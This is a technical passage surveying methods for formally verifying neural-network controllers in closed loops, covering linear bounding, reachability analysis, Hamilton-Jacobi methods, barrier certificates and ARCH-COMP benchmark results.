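A network verifier can also bound the plant and network together if the plant moves in discrete steps. Li and colleagues treat the closed-loop map g(x) = f(x, κ(x)) as a single computation graph of simple operations such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs. α,β-CROWN bounds each operation above and below by linear functions, then combines these bounds backwards from the next state to the current one, as it does within a network.

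Products are common in plant equations, for example when the effect of a command depends on speed. If x lies between l and u and y lies between m and n, then (x − l)(y − m) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

xy ≥ mx + ly − lm.

The signs of the other three such products give one more lower bound and two upper bounds.

Consider the plant xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + xₖuₖ with the controller u = −0.5x, starting from the interval from 0 to 1. The commands range from −0.5 to 0. The bound above gives xu ≥ −0.5x, so the next state is at least 0.5x and never negative. One of the upper bounds is

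xu ≤ −0.5x + u + 0.5 = 0.5 − x,

so the next state is at most 0.5. The computed interval from 0 to 0.5 is exact. With separate ranges for the state and the command, the same step would give −0.5 to 1.

To analyze reachability over many steps, Li and colleagues turn the bounds into a box after each step and start the next step from that box. The command stays tied to the state within each step, but the boxes lose the links between state variables, as they did in the test by Everett and colleagues. Putting several steps into one graph can avoid this loss, but the bounds then pass through more operations, each of which adds some error.

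CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds of this family for loops with continuous-time plants. Such bounds fit easily into a Taylor-model analysis. If the network's lower bound is a₁x + b₁ and its upper bound is a₂x + b₂, a program can take their average as p and half the largest gap between them as ε. This needs no grid or high-degree polynomials, so it suits large networks. However, a linear function can't follow a command that bends sharply within the set, so the program has to split wide sets.

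OVERT approximates a discrete-time plant and keeps the ReLU network exact. It bounds each of the plant's nonlinear functions above and below with piecewise linear functions. Every part of the loop is then piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer solver can search for a violation over one or more steps in a single query. Each query preserves all the links between states and commands within those steps. The only approximation error comes from the plant, and using more pieces reduces it. However, every piece and every unstable ReLU adds a choice for the solver, and each additional step in the query adds another set of these choices.

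### Lipschitz optimisation

DeepNNC treats the state at a given time as a function of the initial state and searches for that function's largest and smallest values, instead of passing sets through the loop. Each evaluation is an ordinary simulation, so the method works with any activation function with a bounded slope.

To turn simulations into a guarantee, the program needs a Lipschitz constant for the whole loop. Let s(x₀) be the smallest margin by which a trajectory from x₀ avoids the unsafe set. If s changes by at most L per unit of distance, a simulation from x₁ shows that

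s(x₀) ≥ s(x₁) − L·|x₀ − x₁|

for every other starting state x₀. An optimiser of this kind chooses each new simulation where the current lower bound is weakest. It stops when the bound is positive everywhere or a simulation finds a violation. Errors don't accumulate from step to step as they do in a computed set.

The difficulty is then in bounding the constant L. In the scalar loop, the state after ten steps is x₀/1024, so L is about 0.001, and a single simulation from 0 shows that the final state lies within 0.001 of zero. But if the program bounds the plant and the network separately, it gets a factor of 1 + 0.5 per step, which makes its bound on L 57.7. This is the same overestimate that separate ranges produced. Bounding the final state to within 0.01 of its true range would then take about 5,800 evenly spaced simulations for one uncertain variable, and the number grows exponentially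 with the number of uncertain variables. Estimating L from the simulations gives a smaller value, but the result is no longer a proof, because the function may be steeper between the simulated points.

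## Long horizons, large starting sets and unbounded time

Tying each command to the state slows the growth of a computed set but usually does not stop it. Everett and colleagues measured the overestimation of four methods over five steps and found that it grew with the number of steps for all four. A large starting set makes the analysis harder from the first step, because more neurons are unstable and the plant's curvature matters more.

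### Splitting the starting set

The simplest remedy is to divide the initial set into parts, compute a reachable set for each part, and take the union. The error of a linear approximation to a smooth function shrinks with the square of the set's width, so dividing each axis into ten cuts the error of each approximation to about a hundredth. The linear approximation of a ReLU is exact in every part where its neuron is stable.

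The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of uncertain variables. The cruise-control benchmark has four uncertain variables, so splitting each one's range into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes. If all six variables were uncertain, there would be a million boxes, and at one second per box the analysis would take 12 days on one processor. The boxes are independent, so multiple processors can analyze them in parallel.

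Splitting the starting set can matter more than the choice of method. In the earlier test by Everett and colleagues, splitting it into 16 parts cut the linear bounds' overestimate of the area from a factor of about 850 to 21. They also tried an older method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that needs more computation. This method overestimated the area by a factor of about 207 without splitting and 20 with 16 parts, but the split computation took 347 seconds, compared with 10 for the linear bounds.

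Splitting may only postpone the problem over long horizons. Shen and Chou analysed a quadrotor in continuous time and found that the computed set eventually grew without bound in 42% of their test cases. Splitting along the quadrotor's three orientation angles reduced this to 24%.

Adaptive splitting divides only the parts that the program can't yet prove safe. Suppose the only dangerous starting states lie near one corner of a six-dimensional box. Halving the box along every axis gives 64 parts, of which the program proves 63 safe and splits the last one in the same way. After five rounds it has 316 parts, whereas a uniform grid of the same fineness would have about a billion. The reduction is smaller if the difficult states lie along a surface that crosses the whole box. Half of the new parts may then need further splitting in each round, which leaves about 34 million of the smallest boxes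 unproven after five rounds.

This is the branch-and-bound method that verifiers use for networks, applied to the whole loop. If time runs out, the program has still proved the loop safe from the starting states in the parts it settled.

### Bounding several steps at once

A program can also reduce the error by enclosing the reachable set less often. The earlier loop rotates its state by 45 degrees and halves it at each step. Computing a new box at every step gave a bound of 0.031 after ten steps, although the true value was 0.001. If the program treats five steps as one function and computes a box only after the fifth and tenth steps, boxing enlarges the bound by a factor of √2 twice instead of ten times, and the bound is 0.002.

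Researchers call a reachability computation "concrete" if it proceeds one step at a time and "symbolic" if it handles several steps jointly. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes the extreme case, one-shot reachability, in which a single computation covers the whole horizon.

For the cruise-control benchmark, one-shot reachability would require analysing 50 copies of the network in a row, with about 5,000 hidden neurons in total. The program also needs a range for each neuron before it can approximate that neuron. A common compromise is to compute boxes step by step first, use them to limit the neurons' ranges, and then solve a joint problem over perhaps ten steps.

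### Working backwards from the unsafe set

Forward analysis covers only one starting set, so an engineer has to repeat the analysis for a different one. Backward reachability starts from the unsafe set and computes the states that lead to it. Any starting set that avoids those states is safe.

With a disturbance, "lead there" can mean two things. Let next(x) be the set of all states that can follow x after one step. Then

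may(P) = {x : next(x) ∩ P ≠ ∅},
must(P) = {x : next(x) ⊆ P}.

From a state in may(P), some disturbance takes the system into P. From a state in must(P), every disturbance does.

The one-variable system xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/2 + wₖ, with w between −1 and 1, shows the difference. Suppose the states x ≥ 4.5 are unsafe. The system can enter them in one step if x/2 + 1 ≥ 4.5, which means x ≥ 7. It can enter them in exactly two steps from x ≥ 12, and in exactly three from x ≥ 22. The starting set [0, 4] lies below all these thresholds, so the system is safe for three steps.

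Now suppose the goal set is [−2.5, 2.5]. The system is guaranteed to be in it after one step if it starts in [−3, 3], and after two steps if it starts in [−4, 4]. From x = 7, it can reach the goal in one step only if the disturbance is −1.

A program over-approximates the may-set when proving that the loop avoids the unsafe set, so that it misses no dangerous state. It under-approximates the must-set when proving that the loop reaches a goal, because wrongly including even one state could make the proof invalid.

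A neural network makes both computations difficult, since it usually has no inverse. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so infinitely many readings can produce the same command, and these readings may lie in several separate regions. A backward program also can't find the range of each neuron from a known set of states, as a forward program does, because that set is what it has to compute.

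Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute a box that contains the may-set without inverting the network. They let the state x range over the system's whole operating domain, describe one forward step from x, and require the result to lie in the target. A mixed-integer solver then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable that satisfy these conditions, which give the bounds of the box.

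The first box is usually much too large, because the approximations of the plant must hold over the whole domain. The program, called DRiPy, therefore takes the box as its new domain, recomputes the approximations and solves the problem again. It stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the box barely shrinks.

The loop that halves its state shows how this works with the linear bounds from earlier. Let the target be [−0.1, 0.1], so the true predecessors are [−0.2, 0.2]. For states in [−r, r], the bounds place the next state within 0.25r of 0.5x, so a predecessor can be at most

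0.2 + 0.5r.

Starting with r = 1, successive rounds give 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, approaching 0.4. Refinement removes most of the excess, but the box stays twice as wide as the true set unless the program also splits it at zero or treats the ReLUs exactly.

Akinwande and colleagues tested DRiPy on three plants from the yearly competition: the cart with the swinging mass, a small car with four state variables, and a rotating rigid body with six. Over five backward steps, DRiPy's boxes were about 3.5, 40 and 2,900 times smaller in volume than an earlier program's. The earlier program often hit the 900-second limit on each solver call on the two harder plants, so the time limit explains part of the gap there.

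To find an under-approximation of a must-set, they guess a box and check it with a forward computation. Their most successful method, CRISP, samples points from the over-approximation, keeps those from which the loop certainly reaches the target, and fits a large box inside their convex hull. If a forward over-approximation from the whole box lies inside the target, the program accepts the box. The samples only suggest a candidate, so poor samples can make the search fail but can't make the result unsound. For the rotating body, this took about an hour and a half.

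### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC combines forward and backward analysis. It divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the target. To prove that the loop reaches the target, it checks that the forward over-approximation after F steps lies inside the backward under-approximation. To prove safety, it checks that no forward set intersects the unsafe set and that the last forward set contains no state that may enter the unsafe set within B more steps.

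In the one-variable example, one forward step from [0, 4] gives [−1, 3], and one backward step from the goal gives [−3, 3]. The first interval lies inside the second, so these two one-step computations show that the system must be in the goal after two steps.

The table compares running times in seconds for the largest networks tested. The forward method, an earlier one from the same research group, proves both properties in one run, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

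| Plant | Steps (forward + backward) | Forward method, both properties | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with swinging mass | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Small car | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Rotating body | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

For the car, FABRIC proved both properties in about a quarter of the time the forward method took. It replaced only three of the 50 forward steps, which suggests that the forward method spent much of its time near the end of the horizon. For the rotating body, FABRIC was faster at proving safety alone but slower at proving both properties. For the cart, FABRIC's extra work never saved time.

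An engineer therefore can't assume that adding backward steps will help. The method needs a bounded operating domain, which a forward computation doesn't need. Someone also has to choose F and B, and Akinwande and colleagues leave automating that choice to future work. Their plant models advance in a straight line during each time step, so the proofs don't cover the exact motion of a continuous plant.

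### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also works backwards, but it computes a number for every state instead of propagating a shape. It starts with a function l(x) that is zero or negative exactly in the unsafe set, such as the distance to that set. The value function J(x, t) is the smallest value of l that the system can reach between time t and the horizon T if it is in state x at time t and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. Therefore

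J(x, 0) ≤ 0 exactly when some admitted disturbance drives x into the unsafe set by time T.

The states with J(x, 0) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, and all other states are safe starting points.

To compute J, consider a short time step r. The worst value from now on is either the current value of l or the worst value after the step:

J(x, t) = min{ l(x), min over w of J(x + r·f(x, κ(x), w), t + r) }.

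For small r, the second term is approximately J plus r times its rate of change along the motion. As r goes to zero, this gives the partial differential equation

min{ ∂J/∂t + min over w of ∇J·f(x, κ(x), w), l(x) − J } = 0, with J(x, T) = l(x).

Here ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the state, and the inner minimum is called the Hamiltonian. A solver starts from the known values at time T and works back to time 0.

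Suppose the gap g between two cars shrinks by between 1 and 2 metres per second and must stay above 10 metres. With l(g) = g − 10, the solution is

J(g, t) = g − 10 − 2(T − t).

The time derivative of J is 2 and the worst closing speed contributes −2, so they sum to zero, as the equation requires. Over a 5-second horizon, J(g, 0) is positive only if the initial gap exceeds 20 metres.

In the usual version, the controller can choose the best command, so the Hamiltonian also contains a maximum over u. The result gives the states from which some controller could keep the system safe. An engineer can compare it with the result for a fixed network to see whether retraining could remove a violation.

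The computation covers every state anyway, so a large starting set doesn't make it harder, but it needs a grid over the whole state space. With 100 points per axis, three variables require a million points and six require 10¹². At four bytes per value, the six-variable grid would need 4 terabytes. The standard solvers also don't bound the error caused by the grid spacing. Their results improve as the grid becomes finer, but they are not rigorous over-approximations like those from a Taylor model with a checked remainder.

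*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the method to controllers that receive an inexact state, x + e. It assumes that the error e lies in a known box and treats e as a second disturbance, so computing the Hamiltonian requires finding the worst combination of w and e.

For an aircraft that taxis by camera, the worst combination of estimation errors can be found exactly. As in the earlier taxiing example, a simple formula turns the network's estimates of position and heading into a steering command, so the worst error in each estimate is at one end of its range. On a grid of about a million points, each computation took at most two seconds. An aircraft that starts on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the estimation errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of the errors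 in a set of test images. The proof assumes these bounds and doesn't show that the network's errors stay within them.

When a network also computes the command, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound its output at each grid point, over all the readings the controller might receive there. This still replaces the network with a range of commands, but each range covers only one grid point, which avoids most of the dependency loss that occurs when one range covers a whole set of states.

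The Hamilton-Jacobi method was tested on a simulated lunar rover whose position estimate gets worse while its headlights are off. Bounding the network's output on a grid of 100 million points took about half an hour, and solving the equation took 20 seconds. The computation found many unsafe states that were missed by simulations of the original controller, which the network had learned to imitate, even though those simulations ran 10,000 random error sequences from every grid state.

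In a simpler rover problem, the backward reachable tubes from NNV had 1.9 times the volume of those from their method for a horizon of 0.5 seconds, and 3.2 times for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor. With only three state variables, this problem suits a grid, and NNV enclosed its set in a box at every step. The comparison gives little evidence about plants with six or more variables, where a grid this fine would be impractical.

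### Invariant sets and barrier certificates

A horizon of 20 seconds is of limited use for a car that may drive for hours. To prove safety for unlimited time, an analyst can look for an invariant set, a set that the system never leaves once it is inside. If I is such a set, the proof requires three conditions:

1. I contains every initial state.
2. I contains no unsafe state.
3. Every state that can follow a state in I is also in I.

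The system is then safe after any number of steps, by induction. For xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/2 + wₖ, the interval [−2, 4] is invariant, because the next state from any point in it lies in [−2, 3]. The interval also contains the starting set [0, 4]. Checking a well-chosen guess like this one takes a single step, while a forward computation from [0, 4] keeps adding new states forever.

A barrier certificate describes an invariant set by a function h. The function is zero or negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. For a continuous plant whose controller adjusts its command continuously, it is enough that

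∇h·f(x, κ(x), w) < 0 wherever h(x) = 0, for every w in V.

h always decreases at the boundary, so no trajectory can cross from negative to positive values. A sampled controller needs a condition that covers the whole control period, because the held command may no longer match the current state.

For a discrete-time loop with the closed-loop map g, the third condition becomes a logical implication: if h(x) ≤ 0, then h(g(x)) ≤ 0. Network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes as input sets, and the set where h ≤ 0 is usually not a box. Li and colleagues solve this problem for a related kind of certificate, Lyapunov functions, by rewriting the implication as an "or". For a barrier certificate, the verifier would check that

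h(x) > 0 or h(g(x)) ≤ 0

at every point of a box that contains the invariant set. States outside the set satisfy the first part automatically. Checking the second part alone over the whole box could fail even for a valid certificate.

Such a check covers only one step, so errors don't accumulate over time. But someone has to find h first, and if a candidate fails the check, that doesn't show the loop is unsafe. Researchers often train a second network to serve as h, which the verifier then has to analyse together with the controller and the plant. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer wrote in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) that for continuous-time systems nobody had verified learned certificates beyond simple linear controllers. The 2026 competition's results on safety certificates for controllers show that verifiers have improved since then.

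### Staying inside a proved envelope

Teuber and colleagues reuse proofs from control theory instead of learning a certificate. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts with a control envelope, a rule that permits several commands in each state. An engineer proves once that any controller following the rule is safe forever. Verifying the network then only requires proving that it follows the rule.

The first proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine discrete commands with differential equations. For adaptive cruise control, the statement has the form

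initial conditions → [(controller; plant)\*] gap > 0.

The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean that the condition following them holds after every possible run. An engineer proves the statement with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, using an invariant that holds after each repetition.

In a simplified example of such an envelope, the lead car drives at constant speed, and the following car can brake at up to 3 metres per second squared and chooses a new command every 0.1 seconds. While the cars are getting closer, the invariant requires the gap to be larger than the distance that full braking uses up, which is c²/6 metres for a closing speed of c metres per second. The envelope always permits full braking, and it permits any other command if the invariant will still hold 0.1 seconds later.

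With a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 17 metres per second, full braking uses 48.2 metres. If the car keeps its speed for one period, the gap shrinks to 48.3 metres, which is still enough. If it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the gap also shrinks to about 48.3 metres, but full braking would then need 48.7, so the envelope excludes this command.

VerSAILLE uses an existing method, ModelPlex, to turn the envelope into a formula that states which commands are allowed in each state. The network then has to satisfy

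if the state is in the invariant, the network's command is allowed.

This property is open-loop, so a verifier can check it without simulating the plant. Open-loop properties were not enough to prove the earlier braking examples safe, but here the proof in differential dynamic logic already covers the plant's response to every allowed command. Teuber and colleagues prove that if the network satisfies the property, the network-controlled system is safe for unlimited time.

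Ordinary forward reachability has difficulty with this invariant because of states near its edge. If the gap equals the braking distance, full braking reduces both by the same amount, so the state stays on the edge. Any over-approximation, however accurate, then extends beyond the edge. A program that uses such sets must either exclude states from which the car could still brake in time or accept sets that extend into the dangerous region.

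The remaining problem is that the braking distance contains a square, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic to handle polynomial conditions for piecewise linear networks:

1. It encloses each nonlinear condition between piecewise linear bounds.
2. It divides the network's input space into regions and collects all the forbidden outputs for each region, so that the verifier has to analyse each region only once.
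3. It runs an ordinary verifier on each region. If the verifier finds violations, it returns the parts of the region where they occur, and the network is linear on each part.
4. It checks these parts against the original polynomial conditions, which removes false alarms caused by the first step.

The last step is feasible because the network has been reduced to a linear formula whose only unknowns are the network's few inputs. Within the given ranges of inputs and outputs, Mosaic is sound and complete, meaning that it reports a violation exactly when one exists. Its worst-case running time is exponential in the number of ReLUs.

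For cruise control, the program took 47 to 300 seconds to prove a network safe or list all its violations. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues analysed, for aircraft collision avoidance, had 270 ReLUs. They also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well in tests with random wind, but their analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where an unlikely sequence of gusts could make it fail.

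Unlike forward reachability, VerSAILLE requires an already proved envelope and invariant. It also requires the network to obey the envelope everywhere in the invariant, even in states that the loop never visits, so a network can fail this check and still be safe when started from the states that matter. Teuber and colleagues say that the main obstacle to further case studies is that few available networks are safe for unlimited time.

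## What has been verified, and at what cost

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition behind the cruise-control benchmark, gives the broadest record of what these tools can prove. For the 2026 edition, Sasaki and colleagues report results from four tools on 12 benchmarks. Some benchmarks include several controllers or starting conditions, so there were 23 separate questions. All four tools ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and nearly a terabyte of memory.

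### The 2026 results

Between them, the tools proved 14 requirements and disproved seven. Two remain open. The table lists proof times in seconds for three of the tools. It leaves out the disproved requirements, one of the cart's three networks, and the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark.

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
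|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with swinging mass, ReLU | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Cart with swinging mass, sigmoid | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Small car driving to a goal | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | not given | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | not given | 20 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
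| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | not given | 500 | part of the set | unknown | no result |

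Every disproof took less than 7 seconds, because one trajectory that violates the property is enough to disprove it. For a 12-variable model of an airplane, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable and found a violation within 0.7 seconds of flight. It computes a rigorous enclosure around that trajectory, so the violation can't be due to numerical error in a simulator.

CORA took 33 seconds to verify the quadrotor. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took nearly an hour, about 100 times as long. JuliaReach found a proof only after its developers shrank each of the six uncertain ranges to a hundredth of its width, which left a trillionth of the starting set's original volume.

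The overview of CORA's results marks the pole-balancing benchmark as verified, but CORA used only 40% of each starting range, or about 2.6% of the starting set's volume. The controller has to bring the cart's position from within 0.1 metres of the centre to within a millimetre and keep it there. It issues 50 commands a second, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency makes the computed sets grow.

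The docking benchmark seems hard to verify because the spacecraft can start very close to its speed limit, which is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance from the target. The difficulty has been attributed instead to the limit's nonlinearity. In the worst starting state, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and moves at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403, so an over-approximation that adds 2% to the speed already exceeds it. JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft stays within the same limit after the tool's developers halved the starting velocities, which makes the smallest initial margin about 28 times as large.

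The fourth tool, immrax, analyzed slightly different systems, in which the network adjusts its command continuously instead of holding it between readings. It proved the cruise-control requirement in 0.12 seconds but found a violation on the single pendulum, where the other three tools proved safety. Both pendulum results can be correct because the continuous controller produces different trajectories. The immrax result for the rigid body is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues list it as a violation in their overview but describe it as a proof in the text.

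### What has changed since 2019

The first edition was much smaller, with three tools and five benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019, *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*). Each tool ran on its developers' own machine. Sherlock produced results for four benchmarks, and NNV and Verisig for two each.

Some of those results covered only a small part of the problem. In Sherlock's published cruise-control run, the lead car started between 90 and 91 metres along the road, a twentieth of the benchmark's range. Verisig's run used a different network and covered 1/640 of the starting set. Both teams said they could treat the rest in the same way. In 2026, three tools each covered the whole set in about 3 seconds or less.

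The benchmark in which a small car drives to a goal has kept the same starting and goal sets. Sherlock took 329 seconds on it in 2019, and the 2026 tools took between 7 and 11. Part of this speedup comes from hardware, because Sherlock ran on an ordinary Intel Core i5 with 8 gigabytes of memory. Times for the cart with the swinging mass can't be compared, because the state variables had to stay between −1 and 1 in 2019 and the current benchmark allows −2 to 2.

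The hardest problem in 2019 was a pole-balancing controller that always pushes with full force, either left or right. Whenever the computed set allows both commands, the analysis has to follow both, and the paths multiply. Verisig covered the first half-second for part of the starting set. It divided that part into 100 pieces and took about 16 minutes for each, or 26 hours in total. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues concluded that no feasible method existed for such controllers. Four years later, Wang and colleagues verified a quadrotor with this kind of switching controller over 30 control periods, which took 13 seconds with POLAR-Express and 16 minutes with Verisig 2.0.

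The plants have grown from at most six state variables to 12. The networks have not grown in the same way. According to both the 2019 and 2026 reports, no controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Recent progress has also been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) found results comparable to the previous year's, and Sasaki and colleagues call the 2026 verdicts essentially unchanged. The main gain in 2026 was in the speed of JuliaReach, whose time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

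### POLAR-Express and six other tools

Wang and colleagues compared their own tool, POLAR-Express, with six other tools on 30 problems. One of the six, RINO, encloses trajectories in Taylor series whose coefficients are intervals. Some tools could not handle every problem, for instance because they don't support ReLU. The last three columns of the table give times in seconds.

| Tool | Problems tried | Settled | Cruise control | Rigid body | Quadrotor |
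|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 30 | 30 | 2.8 | 8.6 | 529 |
| CORA | 28 | 25 | 3.7 | 1.9 | invalid sets |
| JuliaReach | 28 | 18 | unknown | 20 | unknown |
| Verisig 2.0 | 18 | 14 | 1,980 | unknown | unknown |
| RINO | 17 | 12 | 10 | 121 | crashed |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow\* | 30 | 2 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| NNV | 29 | 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

CORA's total includes three answers for a plant on which its reachable sets and simulations disagreed with those of the other tools. Without those three, the total is 22. Its reachable sets for the quadrotor are invalid because they do not contain all the simulated trajectories.

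The 2026 competition has made part of this comparison out of date. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved a requirement for a 12-variable quadrotor whose network has the same shape. POLAR-Express did not take part, so there is no direct comparison with current competing tools.

CROWN-Reach also helps explain the poor result of α,β-CROWN with Flow\*. It combines much the same two components, but gives Flow\* linear functions of the state instead of a range of commands. In the competition, it settled 21 of the 22 questions for which it has reported results. It also splits the starting set and ran on a far larger computer, so the linear functions may not account for the whole difference.

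### How tuning and problem choice affect the results

The developers of each competing tool choose its settings separately for each benchmark. JuliaReach's error tolerance, for instance, ranges from 0.000000001 to 0.5, and its developers split the starting set into 240 boxes for one problem and leave it whole for others. The published times don't include the search for these settings. An engineer with a new control loop would have to do that search, possibly without knowing whether any setting works.

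In the POLAR-Express comparison, Wang and colleagues tuned the rival tools themselves, looking for settings that gave similar reachable sets before comparing running times. This is reasonable, but a tool's own developers may know better settings, so an "unknown" result applies only to the best configuration the testers found.

Reported times also depend on which run is timed. By default, JuliaReach reports the time of its second run, after a warm-up. Wang and colleagues timed the first run instead, and JuliaReach took between 16 and 21 seconds on each of the 24 smallest problems, mostly to allocate memory. Its reported times in the competition were as short as a tenth of a second for similar problems. Someone who needs a single answer has to wait for the first run, but the second-run time is a better guide to how the method will scale.

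Problems with the same name can differ greatly. In the POLAR-Express comparison, the docking spacecraft starts in a square 2 metres wide with a known velocity, and three tools proved it safe for 120 seconds. In the competition, the square is 36 metres wide and both velocity components are uncertain, and no tool has proved the spacecraft safe for 40 seconds. The two versions also use different networks.

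Competition participants choose the benchmarks together. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may favour some tools, and they don't rank the tools. A missing entry may mean that a tool failed or that nobody tried it.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft system whose designers considered replacing its large lookup tables with small networks. A network has to choose among a few advisories, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict", instead of computing a continuous command. This suits a method from Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*:

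1. Divide the state space into cells.
2. For each cell, use a network verifier to find every action that the network may choose there.
3. For each of these actions, bound the plant's motion and record all the cells that it may enter next.
4. Start with all the cells that contain initial states and repeatedly follow the recorded moves.

They first tried it on the underpowered hill-climbing car that Verisig had also analysed. The network has five hidden layers of 30 neurons and chooses between pushing left, pushing right and coasting. If a cell can lead back to itself, the car can stay there forever in the model, so they split such cells until none remained. The splitting produced 341,523 cells, many of them near zero speed, where the car's position barely changes.

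The verifier ReluVal took 73 seconds to find the possible actions in all the cells, while Reluplex took 16 hours. Testing 100 random states in each cell took 173 seconds and missed one action. Following the moves then took a few seconds and proved that the car reaches the goal from every starting state. The proof still held when a disturbance could change the push by up to a quarter of its full strength.

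ReluVal found 344,127 actions in total, so fewer than 1% of the cells allow more than one. Bounding the network and the plant separately therefore loses little precision here. With continuous commands, almost every cell would allow a range of commands.

Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to aircraft networks inspired by the same family of systems. They report safety guarantees from any starting point in the networks' input space, provided that the aircraft's motion stays within assumed bounds. Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions and found that the early ACAS Xu networks can fail to prevent one even if the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and the intruder flies straight. The two results are compatible because they concern different networks and different models of the encounter.

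In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière and co-authors took a third approach, combining rigorous integration of the aircraft's continuous motion with over-approximation of the networks' outputs. Their method can provide useful information even when it can't prove the whole system safe.

The competition's collision-avoidance benchmark comes from Julian and Kochenderfer's vertical system, which tells the pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards the intruder's altitude. The vertical separation must exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. The pilot may respond to a climb advisory with an acceleration between a quarter and a third of gravity.

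CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed four rates of descent with two pilot models, one that always reacts with the middle acceleration and one that always makes the worst choice. Each of the eight analyses took less than half a second. Three produced proofs and five found violations.

A short calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose the network orders a climb immediately and the intruder starts 129 feet below. The equations in the benchmark then give these smallest separations, in feet:

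| Initial descent, feet per second | Strongest response | Middle response | Weakest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 111.5 | 108.8 | 106.1 |
| 22.5 | 105.5 | 102.8 | 97.7 |
| 25.5 | 99.5 | 94.8 | 88.7 |
| 28.5 | 91.8 | 85.8 | 79.4 |

At the two faster rates, even the strongest response comes too late, so no network could meet the requirement. Four of the five violations therefore do not reflect the quality of the networks. The violations are not near-collisions either, because a near-collision also requires a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet, and the benchmark checks only the first ten of the 25 seconds before the aircraft meet.

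### What makes a loop hard to verify

Wang and colleagues say that scaling is limited mainly by the number of state variables, the length of the control period and the number of periods. More variables mean longer polynomials, and longer periods make it harder to follow how the state depends on its starting value. In their tests, Verisig 2.0 handled most problems with up to four variables in about a minute or less, but performed poorly with six. POLAR-Express took at most a few seconds for the smaller problems but almost nine minutes for the 12-variable quadrotor.

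Dimension alone is still a poor predictor of difficulty. The competition tools have proved the quadrotor's requirement, while the two open problems have only four variables each. Nonlinearity doesn't explain both failures either, because the docking spacecraft's equations of motion are linear. It may contribute to the difficulty of the double pendulum, where CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 225 parts. CROWN-Reach proved the single pendulum's requirement in 0.6 seconds, but the single pendulum also has half as many variables.

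The number of control periods matters most when the starting set is large or the target is small. All the competition's complete proofs cover 50 periods or fewer, and the unsolved pole-balancing problem has 500. But POLAR-Express followed the underpowered car for 150 periods in about 3 seconds, when the starting positions spanned 0.03 units and the starting speed was known.

Network size is a poor predictor of how hard a controller is to verify in this range. The small car's controller has 500 hidden neurons and is not especially hard to verify. The two obstacle-avoidance controllers have the same architecture, yet CORA needed 412 seconds for one and 2.3 seconds for the other. The one that took 2.3 seconds was trained with a method that updates the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. Engineers who can still retrain the controller may benefit more from this method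 than from a faster verifier.

Nobody can separate these effects cleanly, because there are so few benchmarks and several factors change at once. A useful first check is how close simulated trajectories come to violating the requirement, because a narrow margin leaves little room for over-approximation.

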